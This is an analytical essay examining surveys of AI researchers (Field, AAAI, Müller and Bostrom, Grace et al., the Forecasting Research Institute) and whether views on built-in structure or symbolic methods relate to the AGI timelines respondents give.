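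That exception is probably due to chance, because the groups were small. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The same reasoning suggests that there were 14 industry respondents and 55 academics. Averages for groups of 14 and 55 would typically differ by 0.35 to 0.4 by chance, and the actual differences are 0.11 and 0.25. The gaps between safety researchers and academics are harder to attribute to chance, because they are about two and a half times what it would typically produce. But they are unsurprising, since people who choose to work on AI safety are unlikely to say that AGI isn't worth worrying about.

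### Doubting the paradigms and calling AGI distant

Individual answers are more informative than group averages. Field reports a correlation of -0.31 between the two statements (p = 0.0043), so people who trusted existing paradigms were less likely to call AGI too far away. These figures imply that only about 80 people rated both statements, so the 95% interval is wide, from about -0.49 to -0.10.

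If we treat the answers as yes or no, as in the earlier examples, a correlation of -0.31 would mean that about 17% of those who trusted existing paradigms said AGI was too far away, compared with 51% of everyone else. The seven safety researchers account for only part of this correlation. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that it would still be about -0.25 after removing the differences between professions.

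Field published 12 correlations with the "too far away" statement. A Bonferroni adjustment for 12 tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0042, and the p-value for this result is slightly above that.

The correlation is a little larger than any correlation between wanting structure and seeing progress towards AGI that would be consistent with the Metasurvey's tables. However, none of Field's nine statements mentions built-in structure, so his survey shows that people who doubt current methods tend to call AGI distant, but not what they think is missing.

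#### Distance mixed with concern

The "too far away" statement is also a poor measure of when people expect AGI, because it combines a judgement about how far away AGI is with one about what deserves concern. Two researchers who both expect AGI in 2060 could answer differently if one thinks 35 years is barely enough time to prepare and the other thinks it is too early to start. Someone who expects AGI within ten years but considers it harmless might agree with the statement because they aren't worried, or disagree because distance isn't the reason.

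Answers to this statement correlated about as strongly with opinions about risk as with opinions about existing paradigms. The correlation was +0.33 with the view that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and +0.30 with the view that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. If people who are unconcerned about risk also tend to doubt existing paradigms, their lack of concern could explain the whole association between this statement and opinions about those paradigms.

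That would require a correlation of about -0.94 (-0.31 divided by 0.33) between the paradigms statement and the one about overstated risks. If the answers about risk had a reliability of 0.6, the required correlation would be about -0.56, which is still large. A link that strong is unlikely, because Field left the paradigms statement out of his diagram of the most strongly correlated beliefs. Still, some of the -0.31 probably reflects how far away people think AGI is.

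Technical background may also matter, since people who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to call AGI too far away (+0.28). Markov random fields are statistical models in which the designer usually specifies which variables depend directly on one another, so knowing about them might be a sign of training in more structured methods. But safety researchers knew less than the others about advanced statistical topics like this, and they were also the least inclined to call AGI distant. The correlation might therefore come more from differences between safety researchers and the others than from any effect of studying structured models.

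#### Timelines that are wishes

The "timelines" in Field's paper are respondents' preferences, not forecasts. Field asked when "we should build AGI", and people could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and dreads it could therefore choose "never".

The answers confirm that wanting AGI soon is different from expecting it soon. If the preferences had been forecasts, people who chose the fastest option would have been much less likely to call AGI too far away, but the correlation between the two answers was +0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Citing Field's survey as evidence that a belief goes with "shorter timelines" therefore requires checking whether the people who hold it expect AGI soon or only want it soon.

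#### An attempt to change minds

Field's survey included a small experiment of the kind that could help show which beliefs influence others. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the nine statements again. Three passages, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about advanced technology. Aschenbrenner's described a dramatic scenario in the near future. The fourth passage was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

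Opinions barely moved. Concern about risk rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Field interprets this resistance as a sign that respondents held coherent worldviews. Another possible explanation is that the sample was too small to reveal anything but large changes, since only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. The passages were about danger, not structure, so the experiment could not have tested whether views on structure affect expectations about AGI.

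### The AAAI survey

The other survey came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. Its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, led a panel of 24 researchers who wrote chapters on 17 topics and surveyed the society's community about them. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 20% were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia, and 53% came from North America.

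The AAAI survey's most quoted result is that 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) treat the survey as an example of asking scientists to reflect on their own field, which they prefer to asking for forecasts. They argue that forecasting surveys treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide researchers' uncertainty. But the judgement that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI is also a forecast, even though it has no date.

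The respondents may also have understood "AGI" differently from one another. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that the field has no formal definition of AGI or agreed tests for it. The headline mentions only language models, but respondents judged "current AI approaches", which include other methods too. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so "current" refers to the systems of that period.

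The question about symbolic techniques was in a separate group of questions on reasoning. Respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques that a system would need for human-level reasoning. AAAI reports that 38.2% put it at 25% or less and 61.8% put it at 50% or more. The 61.8% includes 24.8% who put it at 75% or more, which leaves 37% who chose about half.

The Decoder calls this a "strong consensus" among researchers, which is an exaggeration. More than a third of those who answered thought that a quarter or less could be enough. Only slightly over 55% of the 475 respondents, about 260 people, took the reasoning questions, so the 61.8% represents roughly 160 people, or a third of all respondents.

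Those 260 people were probably not typical of the rest. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research, and people who work on automated reasoning have more experience of what symbolic methods can do. The same problem affects other parts of the survey. Only 31% answered the questions about embodied AI (AI with a physical body), and 36% answered those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter on hype that the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired. Both chapters include a warning about self-selection.

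### Why two totals cannot reveal an association

AAAI's two percentages don't show that the same people doubted scaling and thought AI needs symbols, so they can't establish that most researchers doubt scaling for that reason. Even if everyone had answered both questions, the overlap between the two groups could have varied widely.

At least 37.8% must hold both views, because 76% and 61.8% add up to 137.8%. At most 61.8% can hold both, which happens if everyone who wants at least half of the techniques to be symbolic also doubts scaling. Putting these limits into the phi formula given earlier gives the range of possible correlations. A positive correlation means that people who doubt scaling are more likely to want symbolic techniques.

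| | Smallest overlap | No association | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt scaling, want half or more symbolic | 37.8% | 47.0% | 61.8% |
| Doubt scaling, want less | 38.2% | 29.0% | 14.2% |
| Don't doubt scaling, want half or more symbolic | 24.0% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Don't doubt scaling, want less | 0% | 9.2% | 24.0% |
| Correlation | -0.44 | 0 | +0.71 |

In the last column, 81% of those who doubt scaling want at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, and nobody else does, which would strongly support the story. In the first column, only half of the doubters and all of the other respondents want that much, which would contradict it. AAAI would have published the same two percentages in either case. They show only that, if the same people answered both questions, at least 14.2% doubted scaling without thinking that half of the techniques must be symbolic.

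Only about 260 people answered the reasoning questions, so even these limits are too narrow. If all 475 respondents answered the question about scaling, and 361 of them (76%) doubted that scaling could reach AGI, then the 260 who also answered the question about symbolic techniques could include anywhere from about 146 to 260 doubters. The correlation in that group could then be anywhere from about -0.7 to +1.

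Field's totals have the same weakness. With 27% agreeing with one statement and 42% with the other, the correlation could have been anything from about -0.52 to +0.71 if each answer is counted as a yes or a no. His survey was much smaller than AAAI's, but it shows more about how these opinions are related because he published the correlation itself.

### Three wordings that are easy to confuse

The Metasurvey asked about strong inductive biases designed by experts, AAAI about symbolic techniques, and Field about existing paradigms. These are different questions, even allowing for the reversed wording of Field's, so a researcher could give very different answers to them without contradiction.

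| Wording | What it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-designed inductive biases will be necessary for some important NLP problems (Metasurvey) | What people build into a learner before it sees the data | Whether AGI needs such biases |
| Human-level reasoning needs some minimum share of symbolic techniques (AAAI) | What the finished system contains | Whether people supply the symbols or the system learns them |
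| Existing paradigms can produce AGI (Field) | Whether today's kinds of machine learning could be enough | What is missing, if they are not |

#### Symbols and inductive bias

A system can use symbolic techniques that don't affect how it learns. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi describes a language model that generates an answer and a symbolic component that checks whether the answer makes logical sense. Like Lean in the Riemann hypothesis proof, this component checks a trained model's output, so it is not an inductive bias. Someone who wants every AI system to have such a checker could therefore agree with AAAI's respondents and still reject the Metasurvey's statement about inductive bias.

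Experts can also design a bias that uses no symbols. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small filter to every part of a picture. This builds in the assumption that an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears, without any rule about edges or ears. Symbolic knowledge also need not come from people. The embodied-AI chapter of AAAI's report describes one tradition in the field as based on explicit representations of knowledge, "either built-in or learned".

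It is also unclear what counts as half of a system's techniques. A respondent might have counted components, compared how much computing power they use, or considered how much of the difficult work they do. A program with one enormous neural network and three small logical modules could be 75% symbolic by the first measure and almost entirely neural by the second.

Other answers in the same group of questions suggest that respondents understood "symbolic" loosely. Only 23.7% said that a process must use a formal system and a solver (a program that finds answers by fixed rules) to count as reasoning, and 37.4% said that it must guarantee correct results. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% thought that human-level reasoning would be at least half symbolic but didn't consider a formal system and solver necessary for reasoning. They may have had a looser meaning of "symbolic"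 in mind, or they may have believed that reasoning below human level doesn't need symbols.

#### What counts as an existing paradigm

By 2025, connecting a language model to symbolic tools was common practice. According to AAAI, for example, Amazon Web Services supported "automated reasoning checks", which compare a model's output with a set of explicit rules. A respondent who counted such combinations as part of an existing paradigm could consistently say both that human-level reasoning must be half symbolic and that existing paradigms can produce AGI, but one who took "machine-learning paradigms" to mean neural networks alone could not.

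Field's statement also differs from AAAI's question about scaling in scope and strength. Field asked whether existing paradigms *can* produce AGI, while AAAI asked how likely scaling is to do so. Someone could doubt that more data and computing power will be enough and still think that researchers could reach AGI by combining existing methods. Someone who gives scaling a 20% chance should accept that existing paradigms can produce AGI, but could still call scaling unlikely to succeed.

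#### Doubts that have nothing to do with built-in structure

One of Field's respondents wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought neural techniques could never produce AGI, and neither comment included an alternative.

AAAI's chapters suggest several things other than expert-designed structure that current methods may lack. The chapter on embodied AI argues that common sense can only come from interacting with the world, because text leaves out the everyday knowledge people take for granted. Someone who accepts this may think that language models lack a body, and that a robot with few built-in rules could learn the rest. The chapter on reasoning lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning will need breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods.

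Respondents to the AAAI survey also supported research on new neural architectures, ranking it highest among six approaches to making AI systems more factual. For factuality, 73% called it important or very important, and for trustworthiness, 77% did. These questions weren't about AGI, but the answers show that people dissatisfied with current systems may try better neural networks before they try grammars.

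A new architecture would bring a new inductive bias designed by experts. Whether it would satisfy the Metasurvey's statement depends on how strong and specific a bias must be to count. In 2022, 51% endorsed expert-designed biases, and in AAAI's survey 61.8% wanted at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. These figures cannot show that support for built-in structure has grown, because they come from different people answering different questions.

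## Surveys that asked for dates

Neither Field nor AAAI collected forecasts of a year. Testing the usual assumption directly needs a survey that asks the same people when AGI will arrive and what methods it will require. At least one such survey exists, about ten years older than the Metasurvey. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported on a questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013.

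### Dates and research approaches in one questionnaire

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited four groups to take their survey. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and most were theorists who often distrusted large claims about easy progress. The second had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. The third was the Greek association for AI, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

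Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They avoided the term "AGI", which might have associated the questionnaire with one camp. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
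|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on participants from the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the responses. The sceptical theorists gave almost the same date for a 50% chance of AGI as the most-cited authors did.

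Before giving dates, respondents chose the research approaches that might contribute most to such a machine. They could tick any number of the 17 options, and ticked 4.7 on average. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine abilities such as memory and reasoning) and algorithms from neuroscience, at 42% each. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37%, large datasets 36% and embodied systems 35%. Logic-based systems, the option closest to expert-designed symbolic structure, got 21%.

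Müller and Bostrom included this question partly to see whether people who favoured a particular approach gave different dates. For example, someone who thinks machines need bodies might give a later date. Their paper reports no "relevant correlations" of this kind. This is the most direct published evidence on whether method and date are linked, and it counts against a strong link.

Müller and Bostrom's result is little evidence for or against a weak link, because they print no coefficients and don't say how large a correlation had to be to count as relevant. With 170 respondents, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Pairing 17 options with three dates gives 51 correlations, and two or three of them should pass that threshold by chance.

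One of the survey's results suggests that it could have missed a modest link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group also gave earlier dates, so people who chose this option should have tended to give earlier dates too. If that link was too small to count as relevant, a similar one between choosing logic-based systems and giving later dates would also have gone unreported.

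The question about approaches was also a rough measure of opinion. Respondents who ticked "logic-based systems" thought that these might contribute, not that they were necessary, and could tick "large-scale datasets" as well. Some answers are hard to reconcile. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%. Unless the others skipped the question about dates, they gave a date for a machine that they had said no method would help to build.

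Some of the strongest doubters refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the 2011 conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses, too few to show whether nonrespondents expected later dates.

Müller and Bostrom put their raw data online, so anyone can repeat the test properly. About 36 people ticked logic-based systems. For the difference to be significant, a random member of this group would have to give a later date than a random other respondent about 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if the groups did not differ. The test should compare the order of the dates, not the dates themselves, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers would otherwise dominate. Those answers pulled the mean 50% date to 2081, 41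 years after the median.

Earlier polls were smaller, and Müller and Bostrom, in summarizing them, mention no comparison of dates with views on method. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence and, separately, how much studies of the brain would contribute to machine intelligence. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Other questions asked when people would understand the brain well enough to simulate thought, which is one route to AI. At the AGI-09 conference, 21 respondents put even odds on a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. At an Oxford meeting in 2011, the median date that 35 respondents gave for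 human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

### The large surveys of AI authors

Later surveys reached many more researchers but dropped the list of approaches. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported a late-2019 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 2,652 researchers and received 524 responses, 289 of which included usable dates for human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching this level by 2060.

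*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest surveys. They had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, with response rates of 17% and 15%. Their main definition is stricter, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

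Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues fitted similar curves but took the median of their parameters. These dates are therefore not medians in the same sense as Müller and Bostrom's. The two methods give slightly different dates for answers from an earlier survey in 2016, with 2061 by the first and 2058 by the second.

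#### Small changes in wording

The wording of the question can change the forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should have been close, but the forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than 60 years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and they don't know why. One possible reason is that respondents who were asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, before they forecast a date for all occupations.

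The format of the question also changes the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task. The other half gave the chance that machines could do so within fixed numbers of years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

#### Which traits predicted dates

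Zhang and colleagues tested whether gender, career length, region, citations, workplace, familiarity with AI safety and a few other traits predicted the date a person gave. They report that in a model with every variable included, only the format of the question made a significant difference. They describe the first format as making timelines 57% shorter, but their coefficient of -0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the reduction is about 43%. In a simpler model, people with a first degree from Asia gave earlier dates than those with one from North America. They ask anyone citing these results to add that none would remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

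The larger surveys confirm two of these findings. The effect of format appeared again in 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 people with first degrees from Asia expected machines to match humans at every task about 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Citations and time in the field made no significant difference, although Grace and colleagues had only 200 to 230 people for each of those comparisons.

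Neither team tested views on method. Grace and colleagues came closest by asking how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs, including researchers' effort, training data and better algorithms. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most. But someone can credit computing power with past progress and still think that the next step needs built-in structure. Many respondents also answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspected that these people had misunderstood the question.

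A comparison between conferences provides some indirect evidence. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added four publication venues to NeurIPS and ICML, which brought in a wider range of specialties. People who had published at the original two conferences and people who had not gave dates for all tasks that differed by only about three months. The gap would probably be larger if a researcher's part of the field strongly affected both their views on structure and their timeline. The comparison is rough, though, because some of the added venues also specialise in machine learning.

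Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, which would allow a slightly better test. Some respondents named the area of AI in which they had worked longest, so one could compare the dates given by people in areas with more built-in structure and areas with less. The comparison would probably include only about 200 people, because each respondent saw only some of the questions. A survey from late 2026 seems less likely to help. Its main finding, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, was that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

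### How large a correlation could anyone find?

In Zhang and colleagues' full model, the format of the question was the strongest predictor of the date, but its correlation was only about 0.17 with the other traits held constant. Having a first degree from Asia had a correlation of about 0.13. If views on built-in structure had a correlation of 0.2 with dates, they would be a better predictor than anything Zhang and colleagues measured.

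These correlations are small because dates vary so much between people. The margin of error for the format effect implies that respondents typically differed from one another by a factor of about five. If the median is 40 years away, roughly two-thirds of people would give answers between 8 and 200 years. Doubling or halving a date would be a large change in a headline, but it is small compared with that range.

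Question wording affects the dates people give more than it affects how those dates correlate with other answers. If everyone answers the same question, its wording shifts all the dates together and keeps their order. Wording distorts the correlation only if people interpret the same question differently. Suppose half of the respondents read a definition of AGI as "all tasks" and the other half as "all occupations", and their dates differed by as much as the dates for those two wordings did in 2023. That difference would account for about a sixth of the variance in the dates and reduce a correlation of 0.30 to 0.27.

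One result suggests that much of the remaining variation may not reflect settled opinion. Each of Zhang and colleagues' respondents also predicted dates for three nearer milestones, drawn from a list that included folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. People who expected human-level machine intelligence sooner did not expect these milestones sooner. Perhaps they saw the two as separate matters, but many of them may have been guessing.

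Spearman's correction, described earlier, can be run in reverse to show how much guessing would weaken the observed correlation. The next table assumes that the true correlation between wanting structure and giving a later date is 0.40 and answers about structure have a reliability of 0.6. The last column gives the number of respondents needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Reliability of dates | Largest correlation possible | Correlation expected if the true one is 0.40 | Respondents needed |
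|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 270 |

If the reliability of dates was 0.3, Müller and Bostrom's survey of 170 people would have had about a 60% chance of finding a significant correlation when the true correlation was 0.40. Adjusting for the 17 approaches tested would have lowered that chance to about 20%. The absence of a significant link is therefore good evidence against a very strong association, but not against a true correlation of 0.40. A survey as large as the one in 2023 could easily have detected one that size.

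### Expert timelines in 2026

The most recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Its members include AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

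The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters was 2047.

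The condition makes these dates earlier. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 on the median expert's figures.

A conditional date can also hide differences in how likely experts think AGI is, which may reflect their views on structure. One expert might be 95% sure that AGI will come this century, while another gives it only a 40% chance because they think nobody knows how to build in the structure it needs. Both might give 2050 as their median date if it does come this century. Their timelines would look identical, although the first expert sees about a 48% chance of AGI by 2050 and the second a 20% chance. Unconditional probabilities are therefore better for comparing timelines with views on method.

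The question covers both what AI will be able to do and what the panelists will agree on. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 might answer 2040 if they expect colleagues to take years to admit it has arrived. An earlier question of this kind caused confusion. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its report after critics pointed out that it had presented guesses about the panel's future opinions as forecasts of events.

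The same 2026 survey asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, so it collected both dates and reasons from the same people. The institute's June post on the results includes the dates but not the reasons, and doesn't show whether panelists who cited missing methods expected AGI later.

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. In an earlier round on AI in science, those with low forecasts often argued that the current kind of language model could not do the job, and several mentioned neurosymbolic systems as an alternative. This is the reasoning behind the usual assumption. But people write explanations to justify forecasts they have chosen, and these examples don't show how many low forecasters gave other reasons or how many high forecasters also wanted symbolic methods.

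Recent events suggest that many of these forecasts were too slow. When the survey opened in April, the median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters had underestimated it most and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. A wrong forecast can still show how a person's beliefs fit together, though those beliefs may have changed since.

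### Why the same people need to answer twice

Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys as showing a consistent shift towards earlier dates. The main surveys don't show one.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Earlier survey by Grace's team, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
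| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |

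The only clear shift in dates under an unchanged definition came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also sampled more venues, but authors from the original two conferences gave much the same dates as the full sample, so the added venues don't explain the shift.

None of the surveys in the table can show whether support for built-in structure fell as the dates moved earlier. Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating their exact questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues and Grace and colleagues asked again about dates and the long-run impact on humanity, but they report no answers to the question about research approaches. The Metasurvey collected answers to its statements on structure only in 2022.

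Even a repeated survey would not settle the question if different people answered it. Suppose half of the respondents in the first year think structure is necessary and give 2060 on average, while the other half give 2045, so the overall average is between 2052 and 2053. A few years later, only 30% of a new sample think structure is necessary, and the average is three years earlier. These totals could mean that a fifth of researchers gave up on structure and moved their dates 15 years earlier, or that nobody changed their mind and more believers in scaling answered the second time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) makes this point about forecasts in general and follows named individuals instead. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

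Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by contacting people who had answered the 2016 survey and matching 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined date for these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date from the different samples moved only from 2058 to 2060. The 14-year change was not statistically significant, and a group of 49 is too small to detect any but very large effects.

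In 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters from the expert panel answered a question they had also answered the previous summer. They rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, rather than predicting when AGI would arrive. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Although these increases were small, 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

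Following individuals over time also removes some of the distortions described earlier. If a respondent has the same unusually demanding idea of AGI in both surveys, it affects both of their dates, and its effect cancels out in the difference between the dates. The same goes for their country, their training and any habit of agreeing with statements.

Random error doesn't cancel in this way, because it affects each answer independently. If each set of dates has a reliability of 0.7 and people's two answers have a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of the change is (0.7 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6), or 0.25. With the same figures for views on structure, even a perfect link between changing one's mind about structure and changing one's date would appear as a correlation of about 0.25. Zhang and colleagues would probably have missed it with 49 people, since a correlation must reach 0.28 to be statistically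 significant in a group of that size. With 264 people the threshold is 0.12, so the institute's panel could reveal such a link if its members were asked about both structure and dates at least twice.
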